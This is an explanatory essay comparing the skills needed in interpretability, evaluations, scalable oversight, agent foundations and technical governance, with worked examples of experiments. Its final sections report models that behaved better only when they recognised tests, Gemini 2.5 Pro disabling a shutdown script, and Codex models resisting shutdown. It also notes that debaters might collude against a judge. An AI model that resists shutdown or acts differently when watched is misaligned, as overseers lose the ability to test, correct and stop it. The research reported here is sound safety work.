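# How skill requirements differ across interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight, theory and technical governance

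## What are the five kinds of work, and what counts as a skill?

AI safety researchers try to understand and reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do through misuse, malfunction or the loss of human control. They sort their work into agendas, each with a central question and a usual set of methods. Five agendas make up much of the technical side of the field: mechanistic interpretability, model evaluations, scalable oversight, agent foundations and technical governance. Employers and training programmes in these areas ask for different abilities, and a newcomer usually has to choose an area early. How much the abilities differ in practice is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it.

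Most of the work concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function built in layers, that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that function, and there can be trillions of them (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the values that the layers compute for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Developers start with pre-training on an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter over them, as *Six misconceptions about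 large language models* (2026) explains. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, and the model shifts towards whatever earns reward. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, which lets outsiders study its activations directly.

### Five questions and five products

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Suppose a small network has learned to do modular addition without error: given whole numbers *a* and *b*, it returns the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by a fixed number *p*. Researchers have taken such networks apart to find the procedure they use, and Levine describes a simplified version. Each neuron (a single unit of a layer) works with waves of one frequency. It takes the height of one wave at *a* and another at *b*, adds them and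 squares the sum. The square includes the product of the two heights, and products of this kind appear in the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. By combining neurons, the network produces waves that depend only on *a* + *b* and repeat every *p* steps, which lets it identify the remainder. The write-up of such a finding is a circuit analysis, a claim about which parts of a network carry out which step. Levine's definition of interpretability requires not just a readable account of the network but also a test by intervention, such as changing a part and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted.

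An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might test, for example, whether a model could help a novice develop a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not confidently rule this out. The typical product is an evaluation report, which sets out the tasks, the scores and what a decision-maker may conclude from them. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A low score from a badly prompted model is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

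Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people, often with AI help, judge work they could not reliably judge alone. In debate, one well-known proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. A judge-accuracy study tests whether judges who follow the debate pick the right answer more often than judges who work unaided. Researchers choose questions whose answers they already know, withhold something the judges would need to answer on their own, and compare how often each group is right.

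Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, optimisation and trust in general, rather than in today's models. For example, one of the theory projects at MATS, a ten-week fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, is about when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. Work in this field typically produces theorems. The best-known theorem on this subject concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version studied, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove, within standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barász, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate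 with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

In Levine's account, the argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *S* existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so *S* would be true. Arithmetic can prove this implication about the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *S*, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

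This work doesn't require running a language model, but it is relevant to current proposals. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to programs that have only partial information about each other. In its simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, more transparency led to more cooperation. That is a concern for protocols such as debate, because two debaters who cooperate with each other may be colluding against the judge.

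Technical governance supplies the analysis and tools that AI rules, standards and agreements depend on. In MATS's *Policy and Governance* track, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND mentors work on how one party can check that another's use of AI computing power complies with policy, especially under an international agreement. This work typically produces a verification proposal, which must specify what inspectors would measure, what equipment they would use, and how a cheat might evade them. "Verification" has a broader meaning here than in computer science, where formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification.

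The boundaries between these kinds of work are partly administrative. MATS puts interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight in a single Empirical track because people in all three make progress by running machine-learning experiments. It puts the theory of interpretability under Theory, and evaluations also appear among the governance mechanisms. Technical Governance was a separate track for the summer 2026 cohort, but it isn't among the seven tracks listed for winter 2027 in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*. Baker's projects are now in both the Policy and Governance track and the Systems Security track. A difference between tracks therefore doesn't always reflect a difference between research agendas, and a track as broad as Empirical may obscure differences within it.

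### Four layers of competence

The word "skill" in this field covers at least four things. One is execution, the ability to produce sound work, such as code that runs the intended experiment, a proof without gaps, or fieldwork that gets the facts from the people who have them. Even specialists make mistakes in execution. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. In 2026 the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking open problems for Levine, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July.

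Inference is the ability to work out what a result supports. Levine gives a standard example from reinforcement learning, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent did well, but this was equally consistent with it having learned to reach the coin or to move right. The researchers had to move the coin to discover that it had learned to move right. Someone could have written faultless code for the original experiment and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

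Research taste is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the effort. MATS also counts scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance as part of it. Taste matters as much in theory as in experiment. A MATS mentor in agent foundations warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

The remaining layer is knowledge of a domain or institution. A tester checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs to know biology or work with someone who does. A governance researcher needs to know which agency could adopt a proposal and how that agency makes decisions, and much of this is hard to learn from reading.

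These layers are hard to separate in practice. MATS asks its mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an unsigned analysis from May 2026, found that a single factor of "overall quality" accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates them higher on everything. The abilities themselves may also be correlated. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence about any one layer.

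### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Much discussion of talent in AI safety uses a different vocabulary, which sorts people instead of abilities. It comes from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues published for MATS in May 2024.

An Iterator is a strong experimenter who works in fast feedback loops, running an experiment, reading the result and using it to choose the next one. Ethan Perez is the central example, and the list also includes Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both known for interpretability. Early on, an Iterator may take up a problem simply because others call it useful. They can develop research taste later, through many experiments and conversations with others in the field.

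Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link current experiments to a theoretical understanding of the problem and often originate research agendas. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner are the named examples. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, which distinguishes them from pure theorists, and they choose which to run based on their own models of the problem. They also tend to take a long time to produce anything of value.

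An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but does the most good by making others more productive, as a communicator, people manager or project manager.

yams and colleagues offer these as loose types. They note that few people fit one purely and that abilities converge with experience. The types do not line up neatly with the four layers either. Iterators lead on execution and on quick inference, Connectors on a particular kind of taste, and the Amplifier's main strength, getting a group of people to work well, falls outside all four. Nor do they correspond to agendas, since an interpretability team can use all three.

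### What the evidence can show

Claims about which skills an agenda needs rest mostly on adverts, interviews and selection records. Adverts describe what employers want, which may not be what makes people good at the work. For example, MATS asks empirical applicants for solid Python, ease with the infrastructure for running models at moderate scale, and a sense of which experiments are worth running. Its staff and mentors hope to find these traits, but the advert doesn't show whether past fellows who had them did better work than those who didn't. An advert may also leave out an ability that the employer takes for granted or cannot test.

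Selection data have a different weakness, which is that they show who gets chosen rather than who succeeds. MATS tried out a test of research taste in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* evaluates the test by whether mentors then ranked the applicant for a place. A good result would show that the test agrees with mentors' preferences, but not whether those preferences are right.

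Across three cohorts, MATS found that scores on a timed coding test predicted admission but were unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Coding may still be essential to the work. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and if nearly all of them already code well, differences in coding skill will explain little of the variation in those ratings. Surveys of former fellows come closer to measuring outcomes, but MATS warns that its own survey was voluntary, drew mainly engaged and successful alumni, and relied on their view of what had helped them.

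This field relies heavily on two sets of interviews, which record people's impressions. For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes in the winter and spring of that year with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. All the interviewees spoke anonymously, and the published findings summarise their consensus. Yams and colleagues rank the types that each kind of organisation wants but do not say how many interviewees supported each ranking.

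The study also covers the five kinds of work unevenly. It concerned technical safety, and the researchers left out governance organisations because they doubted they had enough data on them. They also concentrated on work tied to current machine learning, and judged that there were few openings for other kinds of theory. The study is therefore most informative about the three experimental agendas, of limited use on agent foundations, and no guide to technical governance. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, since a group that already has a founder with a vision will seldom advertise for another, even if the field needs more of them. An employee on Anthropic's interpretability team also disputed the ranking as it applied to that team, saying that its most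 pressing need was managers.

MATS returned to the subject in the fourth quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote up the results, which helps consistency but means there is no second analyst's judgement to compare with his. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. This round included policy and governance roles, but its findings about them rest on fewer interviews. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field. It also trains people those organisations hire, and may hear most from employers who recruit the way it does.

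MATS has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The later study was broader and had its own selection of interviewees, so where the two disagree, demand may have changed or MATS may have asked different people.

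## What skills do all the empirical agendas share?

The Empirical track is the largest at MATS and the most common way into technical safety research. MATS defines it by method rather than topic, so it includes interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight.

Grouping people this way makes sense only if much of their ability carries over between topics. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a stream of the programme with mentors who work on subjects from scalable oversight to model internals, and one application covers them all. Fellows hear the mentors pitch projects, then have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. This would hardly work if each subject needed a year of separate preparation.

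Above all, MATS wants people who can plan and run experiments on language models or similar systems and learn quickly from each result. They need good judgement about which experiments are worth running, solid Python skills with and without AI coding tools, and ease with running models at moderate scale. That typically means renting a graphics processor to run an open-weight model, or sending thousands of prompts to a company's model and storing the replies so that a crash doesn't lose them. Fellows should also be able to explain why their work reduces the risk from the most capable models, not just why it would make a good paper. MATS gives little weight to education and seniority here, and past fellows range from undergraduates to senior industry researchers.

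Some projects need skills beyond this core. One stream in the track builds simplified mathematical models of how networks learn and asks for a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics.

### One experiment from worry to report

Suppose some researchers worry that an assistant trained to please its users will start agreeing with them when they are wrong. (This experiment and all its numbers are made up.) They first have to turn the worry into a claim they could disprove, in this case that fine-tuning a model on agreeable answers makes it endorse more of its users' false statements. The skill is finding something to count that would differ if the worry were justified. Researchers who lack it measure something related, such as how flattering the replies sound, but a model can become more flattering without becoming less accurate. Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical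 Research Workflows* (2025), recommend asking at this point what result one expects and whether learning it would be useful.

Next they take a small open-weight model, which they can fine-tune on one processor, and write 2,000 conversations in which a user gives an opinion on a matter of taste, such as a film, and the assistant agrees. None of the conversations contains a factual error, so if the model later endorses falsehoods, it has generalised from agreeing about matters of taste rather than copied false answers. For the test, they write 200 false statements, each made by a user who is sure it is true.

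This step requires care with data and familiarity with the quirks of models. A reader who evidently has experience with this work listed common mistakes below Hughes and Perez's guide. One is taking the first few hundred items of a dataset without shuffling it, because those items may not resemble the rest. Another is prompting a chat model without the official format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Code with either mistake can still run and produce a wrong number.

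The researchers also need a baseline. Almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so comparing against the original model isn't enough. As a control, they fine-tune a second copy on the same 2,000 user messages, with replies of similar length and tone, except that the assistant politely disagrees half the time. This requires skill in experimental control, which means changing only the thing under study. Without it, they would attribute to agreeableness whatever fine-tuning does by itself. The original model is still useful for checking whether the control has learned to contradict people. If it has, it would endorse fewer falsehoods than the original, which would inflate the apparent effect of agreeableness.

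The next step is a quick pilot. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) recommends starting by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, then putting worked examples in the prompt, then sampling many replies and keeping the best. Fine-tuning comes after that, and reinforcement learning is generally a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code. Here the researchers could put ten agreeable conversations in a prompt and see whether the model's answers shift. The skill is finding the quickest test that could change the plan, and researchers without it may spend weeks building something that an afternoon's test would have ruled out. A pilot can also be too small, and the same commenter advises fine-tuning on at least 1,000 examples before giving up on an idea.

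The prompt has some effect, so they fine-tune both copies and use another language model to judge whether each reply endorses the false statement. The first column of the table gives the result.

| Model (all figures invented) | Endorses user's false claim, first scoring | Same replies, corrected scoring | Calls the claim true when asked neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 12% | 8% |
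| Control: mixed replies | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned on agreement | 31% | 24% | 10% |

Agreeable training appears to have raised the rate by 16 percentage points over the control. The researchers then read the raw outputs and find that, of the 62 replies the judge counted as endorsements from the agreeable model, 14 open with something like "You're right to wonder about that" and go on to correct the user. The judge had misclassified these replies because of their openings. When the researchers fix its instructions and score everything again, the gap falls to 10 points. This step takes patience and a suspicion of summary figures more than technical ability, and a team that skips it will publish its judge's errors as findings about its model.

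The researchers still have to look for confounds, which are other differences that could produce the same result. Fine-tuning on chat about films may have damaged the model's knowledge or taught it to say yes to everything. They therefore ask about the same 200 statements neutrally ("Is it true that …?"), with no sign of what the user believes. If either explanation were right, the agreeable model would do much worse than the control here too, but it is only one point worse. Most of the effect therefore depends on the user having stated a belief. This check requires the ability to think of rival explanations and find a test for which they predict different results. Without that skill, the researchers could have mistaken a loss of knowledge for deference to people.

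With 200 statements and one training run per condition, chance could still account for much of a 10-point gap. The researchers therefore scale up to 1,000 statements and three runs per condition, and add a larger model from another developer. This stage requires engineering discipline. Hughes and Perez describe switching from "de-risk mode", in which a researcher works quickly in a notebook (a document that mixes code and results), to "extended project mode", with structured scripts, tests and code review. The switch often exposes bugs, since a notebook lets people run pieces of code out of order. In a large experiment, one unnoticed bug can mean repeating days or weeks of work. Suppose the gap in the small model settles at 9 points and the gap in the larger model is only 3.

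Researchers need to write clearly and judge how far a result extends. In this case, they should claim only that training on agreement about taste made one small model more willing to endorse users' false beliefs, and a larger model slightly more willing. They haven't shown that commercial assistants pick up the habit this way, because companies train on different data and by different methods. Leaving out the larger model and titling the report "AI learns to lie to please you" would overstate the result.

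### Which abilities come first?

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers by then, divides the work into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, though research is usually less orderly than this. Ideation means choosing a problem. During exploration, a researcher may not yet have a hypothesis and tries to gain information as fast as possible by running many small experiments and plotting the data in different ways. Understanding starts once the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test. Distillation means compressing the findings into a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

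In these terms, the made-up experiment began at the understanding stage, after exploration. Someone first had to notice that a model's agreeableness might spread from taste to fact, perhaps while arguing with it about films. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck while exploring because they believe they should already be testing a hypothesis, and they take the lack of a clear next step as failure. At the later stages, the usual mistakes are doubting one's own results too little and leaving the write-up until the last minute. He suggests starting to write a month before a conference deadline, partly because people often discover while writing that they need more experiments.

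Nanda also orders research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Writing, running and debugging an experiment brings feedback within minutes or hours, as does interpreting a single result, though learning to spot subtle bugs takes longer. Feedback takes days for understanding the field's concepts and writing up results, though learning to write clearly takes longer. It takes weeks to find out whether one chose the right next experiment or should have dropped a project sooner, and months to find out whether a research idea was good. In a year, a newcomer might debug hundreds of experiments but see only two or three of their own ideas through to a result, so Nanda tells beginners to learn the fast skills first and rely on others for the slow ones, by taking a problem from a mentor or extending a published paper.

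A skill can be slow to learn and still be just as important. In *My Research Process*, a later post in the same series, Nanda says prioritisation is hard to do well and needs good judgement about how much each action serves the goal of the current stage. It also means dropping weak directions without switching so often that one learns nothing.

Perez's advice from 2024 puts more weight on speed. He gave rough weights to what he looked for in collaborators, with 70 per cent for getting ideas to work quickly. That included 45 per cent for implementation speed (a strong collaborator hears an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked) and 25 per cent for the ability to make things work at all. Driving the project's direction got 20 per cent, clear communication got 5, and things like being a good teammate got the remaining 5. Perez thought most people could become good or better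 at these things with 6 to 18 months of practice, and wrote that he had been bad at fast implementation six months into research.

These weights reflect a division of labour as much as a set of skills. Perez was usually supervising, and he often set the direction himself when working with junior collaborators, so he needed them to execute. None of his weighted criteria specifically covers doubting a result that looks good, which is central for Nanda. In the made-up experiment, a collaborator who could raise the number overnight would have scored well when the result stood at 31 per cent, before anyone had read the replies. Perez also divides a project into exploration, execution and writing, with execution taking the vast majority of the time, whereas Nanda expects that working out what is going on will often take more than half.

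The kind of work explains part of the difference. Perez excluded interpretability from his criteria, which he intended for topics such as scalable oversight and robustness to attack, where an experiment may run overnight. He advised keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can read the results in the morning and launch the next one by evening. Nanda shared Hughes and Perez's 2025 workflow guide with the people he mentors in interpretability. He commented that much of it applies to their work, but that their experiments often take minutes or even seconds and almost an entire project can stay in de-risk mode. Both he and Perez favour quick feedback, and Perez spends about 75 per cent of his own work in de-risk mode.

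### When an agent writes the code

Perez gave the most weight to implementation speed, which is also the ability most changed by coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on request. Willison (2026) quotes a machine-learning researcher who used to test a new idea by building something crude himself or asking a student to run something short. He now gets that first answer from an agent and a few days of processor time, with almost no human effort. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, a guide based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.8, also reports more output for less effort. Both reports are people's impressions of their own productivity, and neither compares research done with and without agents.

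In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advises newcomers on a 30-hour project to leave all the coding to agents and practise choosing experiments and forming hypotheses instead. It argues that they don't have time to learn both engineering and research. This nearly reverses Nanda's order, since beginners start with the slow skills. The approach may suit a short project, but 30 hours leaves little time to get feedback on one's taste.

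Agents can also run the experiments. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes agents that develop software from agents that use code to discover things. The second use is riskier for a researcher who can't check the work. An agent could have built the whole agreeableness study in an afternoon, including the judge that misread 14 replies, but someone would still have had to find the error. *RIL resources i love* (2026), a set of notes on research advice, warns against outsourcing understanding to coding agents, even though they can write, run and interpret experiments. Employers also still require programming skill. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

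### Is this just machine-learning research?

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds people to do empirical safety research for four months under the company's mentors. In its description for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic listed fluency in Python as the only skill every candidate must have. Candidates also had to be available full-time and live in the US, the UK or Canada with the right to work there. Anthropic also looked for a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field, motivation to reduce catastrophic risks, and the ability to implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. It listed experience with machine-learning research, language models or deep-learning software only as something strong candidates "may also have". A fuller account of the criteria adds the ability to make concrete progress on ambiguous problems.

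The same list covered scalable oversight, robustness, mechanistic interpretability and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Anthropic evidently believes that one set of abilities is enough to start in any of these areas. It reports on its current page that over 65 per cent of more than 200 fellows have published work from the programme, and that successful fellows have come from physics and mathematics. This is some evidence that people can start without a background in machine learning. But the fellows had passed a demanding selection process and then received close mentoring, and there is no comparison with rejected applicants.

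The agreement between employers and guides is also less independent than it looks. Perez mentors for both Anthropic and MATS, Hughes was a MATS fellow under him, and Nanda is a MATS mentor too. They may agree because they are right about the work or because they learned their views from each other.

At the level of execution, little in this core is particular to safety. Any careful machine-learning researcher could have run the agreeableness experiment, for example. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, teaches the stages of an empirical project partly from general guides, including John Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*. The general advice in *RIL resources i love* is also close to what the safety researchers recommend: treat suspiciously good results as probable bugs, and don't move on from an anomaly until you understand it.

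The difference is mainly the purpose of the experiment. A researcher who wants a better product could stop once the agreeable model scored well with users, but a safety researcher needs to know whether the model has a fault that the score doesn't show. MATS requires fellows to explain how their work reduces risk. They need that explanation at the first step of the cycle, when they choose the worry, and at the last, when they say what follows for real systems. Even at these steps, a newcomer can rely on other people's judgment for a while. Perez has said that he doesn't think his own intuitions about alignment are particularly strong. He picks a problem that other people consider important and where experiments look possible, and tries it.

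## What does mechanistic interpretability require?

Interpretability researchers run experiments like everyone else in the Empirical track, but they also study the model's internals. In the agreeableness study, the researchers only had to read the model's replies. An interpretability researcher would also ask where in the network the user's stated belief affects the answer, and whether editing the activations there changes the answer. This requires fluency in linear algebra, a working understanding of the transformer (the kind of network behind almost all language models), the ability to write code that reads and edits activations, and unusual suspicion of attractive explanations.

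### Vectors, layers and code

A transformer represents each token of a prompt as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an old open-weight model that beginners often practise on, the list has 768 entries. Each of the model's 12 layers adds to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process each token's vector on its own. The running total is called the residual stream. At the end, the network turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability.

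Researchers usually look for concepts as directions in this 768-dimensional space. They measure how strongly an activation expresses a concept by taking its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A single neuron is rarely a good direction because, as *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes, neurons often have several meanings. Researchers must therefore be comfortable changing basis, which means describing the same activation along different axes. They also need to understand rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. Each attention head in GPT-2 Small compresses what it reads into 64 numbers before writing back, so its output can vary in at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. A researcher who understands rank can see from this that no single head can copy a token's whole vector.

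Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers linear algebra by far the most valuable mathematics for a newcomer. He also recommends some probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and generally advises against studying further mathematics except for fun. In an earlier guide, Nanda and Smith also started from linear algebra and thought most people greatly overestimated the skills they needed.

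Nanda has newcomers write a simple transformer from scratch to make sure they understand the architecture. They also learn a software library such as TransformerLens or nnsight, which lets them save or overwrite the activations at a chosen layer. Errors in working with activations are easy to miss. For example, the first token of a prompt often has abnormally large activations whatever the text is about, and including it in an average can distort the result. Nanda allows at most a month of full-time study for these basics before the first small research projects. The basics are enough to begin independent work, though company teams expect much stronger engineering.

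### Four essential techniques

In September 2025 Nanda listed four techniques that a newcomer should know well enough to code on a small model. One is the search for maximally activating examples. A researcher runs thousands of texts through the model, finds the passages where a given neuron or direction is most active, and reads them to guess what it represents. Doing this well requires reading the data carefully. Even if a neuron's top 20 passages are all about contract law, it might respond moderately to any formal prose. A careful researcher therefore also reads random passages from across the range of activation and tries to predict the response to new ones.

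A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The researcher collects activations for true and false statements, for example, then fits a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive when the activation *h* comes from a true statement and negative when it comes from a false one. The main skill is building the dataset. If the false statements contain the word "not" more often, the probe may detect negation instead of falsehood, and the researcher will only find out by testing it on statements phrased differently. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use. That can be enough for monitoring, and Nanda rates probes as a highly competitive and cheap way to spot users who are trying to make biological weapons.

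Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to deal with neurons that have several meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction and each *f*, called a latent, is the strength of that direction in this activation. The dictionary has many more directions than *h* has entries, but training pushes nearly all the latents to zero on any one input. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept. Nanda expects newcomers to use autoencoders that other people have trained, so the skill is using them while keeping their errors in mind. The rebuilt activation is approximate, and *Automated interp Research Agenda* cautions that some latents don't correspond to anything people can interpret.

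The remaining technique is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. This requires the skill to design a controlled experiment inside a network.

### A steering vector, step by step

Nanda lists steering as useful rather than essential, but it makes a good first exercise because the arithmetic is simple. The researcher has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The steering vector *v* is the mean activation on the happy prompts minus the mean activation on the sad ones.

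With three numbers in place of 768, the happy mean might be (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the sad mean (0.5, 0.5, 1.4). Then *v* = (1.5, 0, −0.4). The middle entry is zero because the two means are equal there. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes. With a multiplier of 2, an activation of (1.0, 0.3, 1.2) becomes (4.0, 0.3, 0.4). Another language model then rates how happy the resulting text is.

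A rise in the ratings doesn't prove that *v* is the model's representation of happiness, because the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets on average. If the happy prompts are shorter or contain more exclamation marks, *v* includes that as well. Researchers also have to try several multipliers, since a small one may have no visible effect and a large one can turn the text into nonsense. They need a random vector of the same length as a control, and a plain instruction to be cheerful as a baseline. Nanda's cautionary example is RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model. Its inventors believed that it relied on a meaningful steering vector, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because the method added a vector large enough to break the model.

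### A patching score and its limits

Patching usually starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so the right continuation is "John". The researcher measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The researcher then reruns the corrupted prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with its value from the clean run, and the logit difference rises to 2.

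Recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

Replacing one activation therefore closed three quarters of the gap between the prompts. This is evidence of cause and effect, which a probe alone can't provide, but it doesn't prove that this part of the network does 75 per cent of the computation. The activation may only carry an answer that earlier layers worked out. Patching another point on the same route might also score 75 per cent, so scores from different places can add up to well over 100 per cent.

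The recovery percentage also depends on the scale. Converting the logit differences into the probability of "Mary", counting only the two names, gives 95 per cent on the clean prompt, 27 per cent on the corrupted one and 88 per cent after patching, which is a recovery of about 90 per cent.

The score also doesn't show that the model needs this activation. To test that, the researcher has to copy the corrupted activation into the clean run. Even this can mislead, because later components sometimes compensate for a disabled one, which makes it look less important than it is. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts this "self-repair" among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a whole network, since it stops researchers getting clean information from interventions.

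The result is also specific to these two prompts. Patching detects only what differs between them, so it can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next. Researchers need many pairs, with different names and sentence structures, before they can make a general claim.

Lastly, a patching score locates an effect without explaining it. Nanda finds that novices often overlook dull possibilities, such as that the first MLP block is very important on every input and has no special role in the task. He advises researchers who don't yet understand a finding to give most of their probability to explanations they haven't thought of. All empirical researchers need this doubt, but interpretability researchers seldom have a known answer to check their explanations against, and an English label can make a set of numbers seem better understood than it is.

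### From circuits to practical goals

The field used to emphasize mathematics more. Daniel Filan's interview with Nanda on the podcast AXRP (2023) covered papers on a mathematical framework for transformer circuits, on attention heads that continue repeated patterns, and on small networks that learn arithmetic. That May, Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team was focused on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers doing this work had to be able to multiply out weight matrices and reason about what each component could compute.

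By September 2025 Nanda no longer recommended studying toy networks such as the one that does modular addition. He thought the field had already shown that some of them are interpretable and doubted further details would carry over to real models. He also thought finding a circuit in a language model wasn't enough for a new contribution unless it revealed something less obvious about the model. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

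Nanda's team announced the same change of direction in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to pick a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, find a "proxy task" on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team drew this lesson largely from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and came to think it had learned little, because nobody knew how a given error affected their usefulness. The team learned more by trying them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as latents that respond to people or places the model knows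 facts about.

The team's main example of the new approach is a case from Anthropic. The rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. When a team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers needed to know how to edit activations, but they didn't need a full account of the network. They also had to consider whether the vector itself contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but says it is important to check.

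Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have also changed the skills required. Most older techniques analyze how a model computes a single token, whereas a reasoning model samples thousands of tokens, each with some randomness. In a MATS project supervised by members of the DeepMind team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model decided when to backtrack, and it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers relied on examining data with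 an open mind and turning a hunch into a test, and did little circuit analysis.

Sometimes the researchers don't need the model's internals. In one of the DeepMind team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Testing the explanation this way was important because a chain of thought isn't a reliable account of what a model is doing. The result may not hold for every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

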